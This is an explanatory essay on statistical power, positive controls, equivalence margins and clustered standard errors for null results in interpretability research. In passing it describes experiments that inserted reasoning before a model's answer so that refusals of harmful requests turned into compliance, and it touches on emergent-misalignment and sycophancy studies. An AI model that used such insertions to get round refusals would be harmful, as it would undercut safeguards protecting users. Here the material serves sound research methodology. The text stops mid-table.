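# Statistical power, cluster bootstrap intervals and minimum detectable effects for null results in small-sample interpretability research

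## What a null result claims and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a trained neural network carry which information, and which of them shape the output. A null result in this field is a report of no effect. For example, a researcher disables part of a language model and its answers don't change, or looks for a concept in the model's internal activity and doesn't find it. The strength of this evidence depends on the experiment's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. A small experiment has little power, so it will often find nothing even when there is an effect.

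Causal claims in this literature rely on null results. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why a model fine-tuned on bad advice in a narrow area gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Removing a set of internal directions throughout that training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. The claim that those particular directions matter also depends on the null result that removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. If the random comparison had been too weak to detect a change, the main result would support that claim much less.

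### What the experiments measure

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Every layer reads from and adds to a list called the residual stream. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in that stream, which is a fixed pattern across the numbers that is strong when the concept is present and weak otherwise.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual tools. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from the activations. It measures how much the activations reveal about the concept, and it can succeed on activations the model does not use. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures how far the output moves. In the paper's example, the researcher copies activations from the prompt "the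 capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checks whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. Ablation is the special case in which the researcher deletes an activation, or one component of it, and measures what the model loses. In steering, the researcher activates a direction and records how the model's behaviour changes.

Ablating a single direction replaces the residual stream h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the direction scaled to length one. This removes the component of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this at all 80 layers of its model, because a later layer could otherwise add the component back. The same experiment ablates a random direction for comparison. In one half of the data, the behaviour under study survived the random ablation even though the ablation changed the text of 42 out of 50 completions,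 so that null result was not due to an intervention with no effect.

Samples are small for practical reasons. A probe needs labelled examples, and Sharkey and colleagues note that building a data set for one concept can take substantial human effort. Patching needs pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, which people often write by hand. Every intervention requires at least one more run of the model. Selection can then shrink the sample further. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), for example, compares only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a research programme on how models refuse requests. One central experiment in that programme ran on 11 matched prompt pairs, then 23, then 42,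 and some other comparisons had between 7 and 10 items per arm. This is only one programme, and other groups may well use larger samples.

### A running example

Suppose a team cuts six passages from each of 20 usable documents, for a total of 120. The outcome is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The team measures it twice on each passage, once with the model untouched and once with the intervention, which ablates one direction. The paired difference for a passage is the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it.

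The mean of the 120 paired differences is 0.010, so the ablation, if anything, raised the probability of the correct answer by one percentage point. Their standard deviation, σ, is 0.20. The probability commonly rises or falls by twenty points on a single passage, but these changes nearly cancel in the mean. The similarity between passages from the same document, ρ, is 0.30. Before seeing any data, the team set a margin, δ = 0.05, as the smallest effect that would matter to it. All of these figures are invented.

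### Error, intervals and power

A different set of 20 documents would have given a somewhat different mean. The standard error is the standard deviation of the mean over many imagined repetitions of the experiment. For n independent inputs it equals σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. If the 120 passages were independent, it would be 0.20/√120, or about 0.018. The correct figure for the example is larger because passages from the same document resemble each other.

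A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The 95% describes the method: if researchers repeated a study many times to a fixed plan, 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value (Patra and Jha, 2026, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*). *Two Kinds of Nothing* (Tan, 2026), a note on null claims in finance, gives a second reading that is more useful for null results, in which the interval contains every effect size that the data do not reject.

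A significance test compares the data with only one of those effect sizes, zero. Its p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the true effect were zero and the other assumptions of the analysis held. Researchers call a result significant when p is below the significance level α, usually 0.05. At α = 0.05, a two-sided test that uses the same standard error gives a significant result when the 95% interval excludes zero.

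A significance test can detect an effect where none exists, which is a false positive, or miss an effect that does exist, which is a false negative. When there is no effect, a sound test gives a false positive at rate α. Power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, writes power as 1 − β, where β is the false-negative rate.

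An experiment's power depends on its sample size and on the size of the true effect, because large effects are easier to detect than small ones. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of the population prefers the second of two dialogue systems. A sample of 100 people yields a significant difference more than 80% of the time. A sample of 25 does so about 30% of the time, so roughly seven in ten studies of that size would report a null result even though the preference is real and fairly strong. By convention 80% power counts as adequate, although a study with that power still misses a real effect of the assumed size one time in five.

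### Two meanings of "not significant"

If two teams run the ablation experiment with a margin of 0.05, one might report a 95% interval of [−0.02, 0.03] for the mean change and the other [−0.12, 0.18]. Both intervals contain zero, and both results have a p-value of about 0.70.

The first team's interval excludes a change of five points in either direction, so the ablation's average effect is too small to matter by the team's own standard. The second team's data are consistent with a loss of twelve points, a gain of eighteen, or no change, so that team cannot tell whether the ablation matters. Both teams could truthfully report that "the ablation had no significant effect," and a reader who saw only that sentence could not tell which result it described. The second interval is six times as wide as the first, so with equally noisy inputs the second team would need 36 times as many independent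 ones to match it.

Tan calls the first kind of result a bounded null and the second a vacuous null. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* likewise explains that a non-significant p-value cannot show whether the true effect is zero. Vacuous nulls do get published as findings. Tan cites an audit by Fitzgerald (2025) of 135 papers with null claims in leading economics journals, where between one third and two thirds of the papers could not rule out economically significant effects.

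*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of confounds in a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to give way to its user), reports both kinds. It tested one model for a position effect in two answer formats. With free-form answers and 196 items, the data limited the effect to within ±4.5 percentage points of zero, which the paper calls a confirmed null. The multiple-choice format had fewer items and a bound of ±15.2 points, which the paper calls "unresolved, not confirmed null".

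The label also depends on the margin. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories drift when they pass between language models, found a difference of 0.009 with an interval of [−0.014, 0.033] on 172 cases. The paper roughly estimates that its design could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more, and that detecting a difference of the observed size would require about 10 to 15 times as many cases. It concludes that it cannot distinguish a small effect from none. That is fair if a difference of 0.02 would matter, but someone who cared only about differences above 0.05 could read the same interval as a bounded null.

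Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, has more than eleven thousand paired trials and notes that, with that many, an effect far too small to matter would still produce an interval that excludes chance. Whether an interval contains zero depends as much on the size of the experiment as on the size of the effect.

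### An earlier warning from language processing

Card and colleagues raised this problem for natural language processing in 2020. For each of the standard test sets that researchers then used to compare models, they estimated the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that a comparison would detect with 80% power. They compared these estimates with the average improvement that papers were claiming.

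| Test set | Examples | Minimum detectable effect (points of accuracy) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |

On these three of the nine test sets, the typical improvement was well below what the test could detect. The other six, all larger, were adequate by this measure. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the individual comparisons they collected had adequate power. Most of the papers had published no significance test, so these figures rely on a regression that predicts how often two models agree. They describe the field as of May 2020 and do not cover interpretability experiments. Still, MRPC and SST-2 have well over a thousand examples each and were too small for the differences people wanted to measure. This suggests that an experiment on 23 prompt pairs would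 also be too small, unless its effects were much larger or its measurements much less noisy.

Low power also distorts positive findings. Card and colleagues warn that when a result from a small experiment is significant, the estimated effect tends to be too large, because only an unusually large estimate reaches significance.

Some recent papers report null results together with the smallest effects they could have detected. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which had only 12 clusters of related observations, used simulations to estimate the minimum detectable effect for each of its tests. For one group of effects, no value in the simulated range was detectable, so the paper gives no minimum for that group and readers can draw no conclusion from that null result.

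### Certified nulls

A certified null is a claim that an effect is smaller than a stated margin, supported by an interval computed at the level of the independent unit and by a positive control.

The independent unit is whatever the experiment samples separately. In the running example that is the document, because six passages from one document partly repeat the same information. Nadaf similarly uses the prompt as the unit, because several answers to one prompt resemble each other and counting each as independent would overstate the sample size.

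A positive control shows that a measurement detects an effect in a case where the researcher knows the effect is present. A confidence interval alone cannot show this. Reblitz-Richardson describes a test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, in which the experimenter inserted exculpatory reasoning before the model's answer to see whether refusals of harmful requests would turn into compliance. None of the 7 refusals did. With no events in n trials, the upper 95% limit is roughly 3/n, so this result is still compatible with a true rate of about 43%. The larger problem was that the model refused these requests so firmly that a moderate push towards compliance could not show up in the results. Stronger insertions later turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance. Testing more requests of the same kind with the original insertion might only have narrowed the interval around a misleading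 zero.

"Certified null" is not a standard term. Papers also call this kind of claim "equivalence" or "bounded absence". The formal procedure is an equivalence test, which can reject the hypothesis that the effect is as large as the margin. The closest usage is in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which separates detection (finding evidence of a difference) from certification (proving that the difference is smaller than a margin declared in advance). *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of claims that models improve themselves, also refers to certifying a null, but its null is a measured baseline of random fluctuation.

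Even with a sound positive control, a result is a certified null only if its whole interval fits inside the margin. In the running example, the observed mean of 0.010 is well inside the margin of 0.05, but the interval may extend beyond it. The interval's width depends on how much independent evidence the 120 passages from 20 documents contain.

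## Deciding what effect would matter and whether the measurement can register it

The verdict in the running example depends on a margin of 0.05, which the team has to choose on other grounds because it cannot be derived from the 120 paired differences. The team also has to show that its measurement would change if an effect of that size were present, because a measurement that cannot change will give a narrow interval around zero whether or not the effect exists.

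### Choosing the margin

A sensible way to set a margin is to take a fraction of a positive control's effect. In the running example, the control intervention changes the probability of the correct answer by 0.25. The team decides that anything under one fifth of that is too small to matter, which gives δ = 0.05. The team ran the control in a pilot on other documents, so it could set the margin before collecting any of the 120 paired differences.

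This lets a reader judge the size of the margin. A change of 0.05 in a probability means little by itself, but it means more next to an intervention that achieves 0.25. Reblitz-Richardson reports effects in a way that allows this kind of comparison. In one experiment on the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, copying the whole activation between matched harmful and harmless requests changed the refusal measure by −0.083. Copying only the part in a small set of moral directions changed it by −0.028, about a third as much.

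The same experiment could not reliably detect an effect as small as one fifth of the full effect. With 23 matched pairs, its stated minimum detectable effect was 0.024, or 29% of the full effect, while a margin of one fifth would be 0.017. If a team raised the margin to whatever its design could detect, the margin would depend on the team's resources rather than on the smallest effect that matters.

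Setting the margin as a share of a control's effect has several weaknesses. The control's effect is an estimate. If the true figure in the running example were 0.15, one fifth of it would be 0.03, and a margin of 0.05 would be too wide. Taking the share from the lower end of the control's confidence interval guards against this. A very destructive control also produces a wide margin, so the team needs to justify its choice of control. The share becomes unreliable when the control barely changes the outcome. On Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson compared two effects expressed as shares of the effect of a full patch that could barely change the outcome, and the interval for the comparison ran from −2.3 to 4.9. Finally, the choice of one fifth is a judgement that the team cannot settle by experiment.

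A margin can instead come from a change in behaviour that has practical consequences. If the model samples its answers according to their probabilities, a fall of 0.05 in the mean probability of the correct answer means about five more wrong answers in every hundred. A team that knows how many extra errors it can accept in its application can convert that number into a margin. This kind of margin is probably the easiest to defend to an outsider.

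Many interpretability outcomes, however, can't be translated into effects on users this way. Nobody knows how a small change in the projection of an activation affects a user. Even a change in probability may not show how much the model's answers change. If the model always gives its most likely answer, a drop of 0.05 in the probability of the correct answer changes nothing when that answer is well ahead, but may change many answers when two candidates are nearly tied.

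The remaining option is to ablate many random directions, matched in size to the one under study, and use a high percentile of their effects as the margin. Any disturbance changes the output somewhat, so an effect within that range does not distinguish the direction under study from a random one. This method requires no judgement about consequences, so it suits outcomes that are hard to interpret.

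However, this margin tends to be wider in smaller experiments, because each random direction's measured effect includes sampling error. Researchers could therefore declare an effect negligible more easily with less data. Suppose that no random direction had any true effect and that the paired differences for each had the running example's standard deviation of 0.20. With 120 independent passages, 95% of the measured effects would fall within about ±0.036. With 30 passages, the range would be about ±0.072.

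The result also depends on how the team draws the directions. Reblitz-Richardson drew them to match the covariance of the model's activations, or how the numbers in an activation vary together. In Qwen2.5-7B a single dimension carried 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed along it. The test measured what fraction of a direction lay inside a set of moral directions. The 95th percentile for random directions was 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, so almost any result would count as a null if that were the margin. In OLMo-3 the 95th percentile was 0.26.

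Two ways of repairing such a comparison can also give opposite results. On one measure, rescaling every dimension gave the refusal direction a value of 0.20, above the comparison directions at 0.10. Deleting the dominant dimensions gave it a value of 0.21, below the comparison directions at 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that when the two repairs disagree, the researcher should change the position or format of the measurement.

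Random directions therefore seem better suited to serving as the baseline than to setting the margin. The margin should preferably come from a practical consequence where one exists. Otherwise, a conservative fraction of a positive control's effect is a reasonable substitute.

### No effect compared with what

The claim "the ablation had no effect" is incomplete without a baseline. Researchers could compare the ablated model with the untouched model or with the same model after a random intervention of equal size, and the two comparisons can give different results.

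Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct while it wrote stories. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning a change in the relations between characters, then added the probe's direction to the model's activations throughout the writing. They measured the average share of a story's events that were social. At each steering strength, they generated 100 stories in each of four conditions: steering towards social events, steering away from them, adding one fixed random direction of equal size, and no steering.

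Steering along the random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points at the second-highest strength (95% interval 1.9 to 11.2) and by 7.8 points at the highest (2.7 to 12.9). The table gives the effect of steering against both baselines, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The strengths are multiples of the natural spread of activations along the direction.

| Strength | Steering | Against no steering | Against the random direction |
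|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | towards social events | +3.6 [−1.3, 8.5] | +6.7 [1.9, 11.1] |
| 8 | away from them | −13.7 [−18.5, −8.7] | −10.6 [−15.1, −6.1] |
| 16 | towards | +17.1 [12.5, 21.9] | +23.7 [18.7, 28.6] |
| 16 | away | −24.4 [−28.9, −19.8] | −17.8 [−21.9, −13.6] |
| 32 | towards | +26.1 [18.8, 33.4] | +33.9 [27.4, 40.2] |
| 32 | away | −32.7 [−37.2, −28.0] | −24.9 [−29.0, −20.7] |

The first row matters most for null results because the same 100 steered stories differ significantly from the random-direction baseline but not from the no-steering baseline. At the higher strengths, steering works by comparison with either baseline, but the size of the effect differs by about seven points depending on which one is used.

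The right baseline depends on the claim. A claim that an intervention leaves behaviour unchanged should be tested against the untouched model, because a user of the steered model would see all of the change, including whatever part any disturbance would cause. A claim that a particular direction plays no special role should be tested against several random directions, since one may be unusual. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their single random direction is a limited control.

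Reblitz-Richardson used 20 random directions in a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An earlier test had steered this model along a "harmfulness" direction and found that 23% of its replies flipped between compliance and refusal, but it had no random baseline. In the later test, on 100 items, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies. For random directions of the same length, the 95th percentile of the flip rate among replies that had been close to the threshold was 61% at the lower steering strength and 83% at the higher. So the flip rate did not single out the harmfulness direction, and the earlier figure did not reproduce.

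The count of zero flips also doesn't mean that steering had no effect. Steering with the harmfulness direction pushed every reply's underlying score towards the safe side, by an average of 2.1 at the lower strength and 2.6 at the higher. The scores averaged −1.8 before steering, which was already on the safe side, so a count of flips could hardly register a push in that direction.

### Measurements that cannot move

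In the flip test, the intervention worked, but the outcome measure did not register its effect. Reblitz-Richardson describes a more basic failure, in which a measurement could not detect what it was meant to measure.

The projection test mentioned above computes what fraction of a direction's length lies inside a subspace, here the space spanned by three moral directions. A low score for the refusal direction would naturally suggest that refusal does not draw on moral content. To check the test, the experimenter projected each moral direction onto the space spanned by the others. These known moral directions should have scored high, but at the position just before the answer begins in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557).

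A direction that belongs in the space would fail the test for belonging, so a low score for the refusal direction at that position is no evidence that it is absent. Moral directions may still score as high as a typical random direction, because 0.557 is a high percentile of the random scores, not their average.

This happened because activations at that position vary in few dimensions. The participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of dimensions, was 14.7 there, compared with 40 or more at positions that carry the text of the request. A random direction in d dimensions has roughly √(k/d) of its length inside a k-dimensional subspace. For three moral directions in 14.7 dimensions, this is √(3/14.7), or 0.45. The known moral directions scored about the same as a random direction would, and more prompts would not have changed that.

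A low participation ratio is only a warning sign, so researchers should use the positive control's score to judge whether the test works. GPT-OSS-20B had a similarly low ratio at the corresponding position, but its known moral directions scored 0.53 against a random threshold of 0.48, so the test still worked there.

A more familiar problem occurs when an outcome is already at the end of its range, like the GPT-OSS refusals in the previous section. On Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson swapped the activations of matched requests and measured the change in refusal. The median change was +0.029 with a standard deviation of 0.31, and the sign varied from pair to pair. The same patch on OLMo gave a clear change of −0.083. The Llama result could have meant that refusal did not depend on the swapped content, or that the patch was broken.

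The same swap also changed the model's moral judgement of the requests, with an interval that excluded zero, which ruled out a broken patch. The problem was the refusal measure, because the model already refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful requests. A second outcome of this kind shows that the intervention reached the model, but measuring its effect on refusal requires a test in the other direction or on requests that the model refuses about half the time. A calculation from the saved data showed that no feasible number of additional pairs would have given the original design enough power.

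The running example could have the same problem. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.03 on some passages before the ablation, the probability could not drop by 0.05 on those passages. Such passages pull the mean change towards zero and narrow the interval, which makes the result look like a well-bounded null. The team should check the distribution of probabilities without the ablation before interpreting the mean change.

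Sometimes almost no inputs fall in the middle of the range. In the GPT-OSS experiment, only 5.6% of items were neither almost always refused nor almost always answered. Reblitz-Richardson therefore used insertions of increasing strength and a continuous measure of the model's internal state. A more sensitive outcome like this needs its own baseline. The internal measure shifted steadily towards compliance, but about one random direction in five shifted as far (p between 0.17 and 0.23), so only the change in behaviour could count as evidence.

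An outcome at the bottom of its range can produce a false effect as well as a false null. Jung and colleagues first tried their steering on a second model, Gemma-4-31B-it, with 30 stories per condition. At the two highest strengths, every steered story degenerated into text with no identifiable events, which the scoring rule counted as zero. Steering towards social events and steering away from them therefore both appeared to lower the share of social events by the full unsteered average, which was 23.7 points at one strength and 26.5 at the other. Comparing the two directions with each other would have given a difference of exactly zero with no spread, which looks like an extremely precise null.

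A statistical test can also be unable to produce a positive result. Jung and colleagues ran one family of 1,300 comparisons between probes and text-based predictors. Their correction for multiple testing required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/1,300, or about 0.00004. But they computed the p-values from 10,000 random resamples, which can't give a value below about 0.0001, so no comparison could have been significant whatever the data. They point this out and draw no conclusion from the lack of significant results.

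Zhang and Yao (2026) report a similar case in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, from their work on how people respond to sound. An early version of one analysis computed a rank correlation from four averaged points, for which the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.083. They replaced it with a test on 80 separate audio excerpts. Working out the smallest p-value that a planned test can produce takes a minute and is worth doing before running the experiment.

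### How positive controls fail

The general protection against these failures is a positive control, a case with a known effect. If no such case exists, a team can try to create one by training, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* did with a fine-tuned model. But the control can also go wrong, because it is itself an experiment.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) is an unusually complete example. It studies sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers usually name a feature after the concept that is most common where the feature is active. To test whether such a feature matters for predicting its concept, the paper removes the feature's contribution and checks whether the model's predictions worsen more on the concept than elsewhere, with a threshold of 1.96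 standard errors.

Of 405 features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but belonged to other concepts. The remaining 55% of the 405 are null results. Either those features have no specific effect on their concept, or they have one that the test did not detect.

To separate these, the paper ran the same test on directions that should pass. For each concept, it removed the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the activations raises the model's score for that concept fastest. It did this in four arms, each pairing one Pythia language model with one layer.

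| Arm | Control detected | Control had the wrong sign | Features that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

The test's sensitivity in the last arm is unknown, despite the detection rate of 0.07, because the gradient-direction control failed there. In 93% of cases (third column), removing the gradient direction damaged predictions of the concept less than it damaged other predictions, so the control did not produce the intended effect. The test also passed 42% of the features in that arm and only 2% of their matched controls (last column), which suggests that it is not nearly insensitive.

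The paper relies on the control only where the wrong sign occurs in fewer than 10% of cases, which leaves the two Pythia-160M arms. Their combined detection rate is 0.90, but only 40% of their features passed. On that evidence, missed effects of the control's size explain only a small part of the failures.

There are two reasons to discount the 0.90 somewhat. The same score determines both whether a control is valid and whether the test detected it, as the paper acknowledges. A gradient direction is also easy to detect because it is chosen for its influence on the concept, so a test that detects it may still miss a weaker effect that would matter.

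The running example has this second weakness. Its control shows that the measurement registers a change of 0.25, which is five times the margin of 0.05. To support a claim about effects of 0.05, the team would do better to add a weaker control, for instance by removing only part of the component, and adjust it until its effect is close to the margin. If the measurement registers that effect too, the control supports the claim.

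A control also covers only the intervention it tests. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* ran a second experiment that switched each feature on where it was normally silent, to test whether this helped the model predict the concept. Of the 222 features that had failed the removal test, 100 passed this one. The second experiment had no matched controls, so some of those passes may be spurious. Still, describing all 222 as having no effect on their concept would have been a mistake, because the first test showed only that removing them had no detectable specific effect.

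### A working instrument with too few observations

A team can learn nothing from a null result even with a sensible margin, the right baseline and a control that passes. The clearest demonstration is by Zhang and Yao, who studied human listeners rather than language models.

They withdrew skin-conductance recordings from 94 people because no participant passed both of the checks they had set in advance, and did not count this as a negative finding. When one of their audio edits did not change the acoustic property it was meant to, they reported a failed manipulation rather than a null effect.

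In one analysis, they used electrical recordings from 31 people to test whether each listener's brain activity tracked that person's own ratings of music. As a positive control for each person, they tested whether the recordings could predict how far into the session a trial had occurred, which should be possible because electrode contact and alertness drift over time. The control succeeded for 29 of the 31. They then ran 248 tests of the link between brain activity and ratings, one for each listener on each of eight rating scales. Nine were significant at the 0.05 level, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance, and none survived correction for multiple testing.

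They also removed the interference caused by eye movements. This strengthened the control, which had passed for only 26 listeners before the cleaning, but the number of significant results for the ratings fell from 13 to 9. Because the measurement had become more sensitive, the null looked convincing at this point, and noise in the recordings no longer seemed a likely explanation.

Zhang and Yao then calculated the power by generating artificial data with the same statistical structure as the recordings, inserting associations of known strength, and running the identical analysis. With about 30 rated trials per listener, the analysis detected a fairly strong correlation of 0.40 only 10% to 13% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and it detected a correlation of 0.20 at about the false-positive rate. The control had passed because drift over a session is a much stronger signal. They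 concluded that the individual-level result was uninformative about correlations below about 0.5, and warned that a null result can be uninformative even when its controls pass.

A second set of recordings confirmed the problem with an effect that was certainly present, the brain's response to a tone. The analysis detected this response in 72 of 75 listeners with 240 tones per person, but in only 53% of them with 30 tones.

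In the simulation, detecting a correlation of 0.40 with 80% power took 314 observations per listener, about ten times as many as the study had. Recruiting more listeners would not have helped, because the question was about individual listeners, and each had too few observations.

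## Counting independent inputs when they share source documents

In the running example, the 120 passages come from only 20 documents. Suppose one document is a court judgment. Its six passages share a topic and a style, and they are about equally hard for the model. They also rely on some of the same facts, so a name in the first passage may be the correct answer in the fourth. If the ablated direction carries something the model uses to read legal text, the ablation will probably lower the probability of the correct answer in most of the six passages. If it doesn't, the ablation will probably have little effect on any of them. The sixth paired difference can therefore be guessed reasonably well from the other five, so it adds less information than one from a new document would.

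The formula σ/√n relies on the tendency of different inputs' chance deviations to cancel in the mean. A deviation shared by six passages from the same document does not cancel among those six, so the formula gives a standard error that is too small and an interval that is too narrow. This can lead a researcher to report a false positive, or to claim a null from an interval that fits inside the margin only because the same evidence was counted several times.

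### The design effect

The size of the correction follows from the variance of a mean. Suppose that n paired differences each have variance σ², that two differences from the same document have correlation ρ, and that two from different documents have correlation zero. The variance of their sum equals all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are n variances of σ² each. With m passages per document, every passage has m − 1 partners, which makes n(m − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of ρσ² each. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the mean:

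Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term σ²/n is the variance for independent inputs, and the bracket is the design effect. The intraclass correlation ρ is also the share of the variance that lies between documents. Each paired difference is the sum of a part common to its document, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Two passages from one document share only the first part, so the correlation between their differences is ρσ²/σ², or ρ.

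In the running example, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.30 = 2.5. The effective sample size is 120/2.5 = 48, the number of independent passages that would give equally precise results. The standard error is therefore 0.20/√48, or 0.029, instead of 0.018.

The design effect would be 1 if passages from the same document were unrelated and 6 if they were identical, in which case the 120 passages would count as 20. Taking more passages from the same documents helps less and less, because the effective sample size can never exceed G/ρ, about 67 here.

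The effective sample size is even smaller when documents supply unequal numbers of passages. The formula still works approximately if m is the sum of the squared passage counts per document, divided by n. If ten of the documents supplied two passages each and the other ten supplied ten each, m would be 8.7 instead of 6, the design effect would rise to 3.3, and the effective sample size would fall to about 36.

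### Estimating ρ from the data

An analysis of variance gives an estimate of ρ from two quantities. The between-document mean square, MSB, is m times the variance of the document means. The within-document mean square, MSW, is the average variance of passages around their own document's mean. On average, MSB equals σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] and MSW equals σ²(1 − ρ). Solving these two equations for ρ gives the estimate:

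ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1)MSW)

Mean squares of 0.100 and 0.028 would match the running example, since 0.072/0.240 = 0.30.

When every document contributes the same number of inputs, the standard error of the mean is √(MSB/n), which is again 0.029. A team can get the same figure by averaging the six differences within each document and computing the standard error from the 20 averages. It therefore doesn't need an estimate of ρ to analyse a finished experiment, though it does need one to plan the next.

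Twenty documents give only a rough estimate of ρ. If the paired differences are normally distributed, the 95% interval for ρ in the running example is about 0.13 to 0.53, so the design effect could be from 1.7 to 3.7. With fewer documents, the estimate can easily be zero or negative by chance, so such an estimate would not justify going back to the naive standard error.

### The correlation of the effect, not of the outcome

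In these formulas, ρ is the within-document correlation of the paired differences, which can be very different from that of the raw outcome. Suppose the model gives correct answers a probability near 0.9 throughout one document and near 0.2 throughout another. The raw probabilities are then strongly correlated within documents. Subtraction removes each document's shared level, so if the ablation changes the probabilities in both documents by about the same amount, the paired differences may have almost no correlation.

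The ablation's effect can also be correlated within documents when the raw probabilities have little correlation, for example if all the documents are equally hard but the ablation helps on some and hurts on others.

Using the wrong ρ can therefore make the reported standard error too large or too small. In the running example, a team that put the ρ of the raw probabilities into the formula would report a standard error of 0.039 if that ρ were 0.70, and 0.020 if it were 0.05.

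*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar result for treatment effects in economics. In its variance formula, the term for clustered sampling depends on how far each cluster's average effect lies from the overall average. This term is zero when every cluster has the same average effect, however much outcomes differ between clusters.

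The same distinction limits what interpretability researchers can conclude from the best-known figures for language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the clustered standard error by starting from the naive variance and adding the product of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same cluster. The table compares the clustered and naive standard errors, in percentage points, for Anthropic models of the time on three benchmarks. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the clustered to the naive standard error.

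| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive | Clustered | Ratio | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM includes the same mathematics question in several languages. RACE-H has a larger effective number of questions than DROP, although it has barely a third as many in total. Miller concluded that some published intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks, including those in Meta's Llama 3 report, were probably too narrow.

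These figures describe the raw scores of single models, so a team planning an ablation should not copy a ρ from them. Miller also gives a version of the formula for paired differences, which applies directly to an ablation. For the running example, this version gives 0.028 rather than 0.029 because it omits the usual small correction factor of G/(G − 1).

### Which population the claim covers

All of this assumes that the document is the right unit. The right unit depends on how the team obtained its inputs and how broadly the claim is meant to apply.

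Psychologists have argued about how to account for the choice of words in an experiment since Clark published *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* in 1973. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) retells his example. Two researchers test the same hypothesis about language, each with a different sample of 20 words, and get significant results that contradict each other. Their tests allowed for chance in everything except the choice of words, so neither result supported a claim about words in general.

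An ablation study has the same flaw if it uses one set of documents to support a conclusion about text in general, but its standard error doesn't account for the choice of documents.

According to Abadie and colleagues, clustering is necessary if the sample includes only some of the clusters in the population of interest, or if whole clusters received the treatment together. In a paired ablation experiment, every passage goes through the model both with and without the intervention, so only the sampling condition matters. A researcher cannot determine from the data whether that condition holds, because a sample contains no information about whether other clusters exist.

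In the running example, the rule gives three different standard errors for the same 120 numbers, depending on which documents the claim covers. If the claim covers only these 20 documents, and the team drew the passages at random within each, only the within-document variance contributes to the error, and the standard error is √(0.028/120), or 0.015. If the 20 documents are a small sample from an effectively unlimited supply, the standard error is 0.029. If they are a random half of the 40 that the claim covers, the squared standard error is halfway between those of the other two cases, which gives a standard error of 0.023.

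Most interpretability claims seem meant to apply beyond the documents tested, since researchers are rarely interested in how a direction behaves on 20 particular articles. A team could legitimately report 0.015 if it states that its conclusion covers only those documents.

Clustering when it isn't needed is also a mistake, because it makes intervals too wide. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in an earlier draft of the same paper, simulated a population of 100 clusters and drew individuals from it completely at random. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, and its intervals contained the true effect every time. Intervals seven times too wide would make a null result uninformative, even when the data could rule out all but small effects.

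### Finding the unit in practice

The team first lists everything that two inputs might share. It is easiest to record each one as a column in the data file while collecting the inputs. The team then groups the inputs at the level at which it sampled them.

| What the inputs share | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
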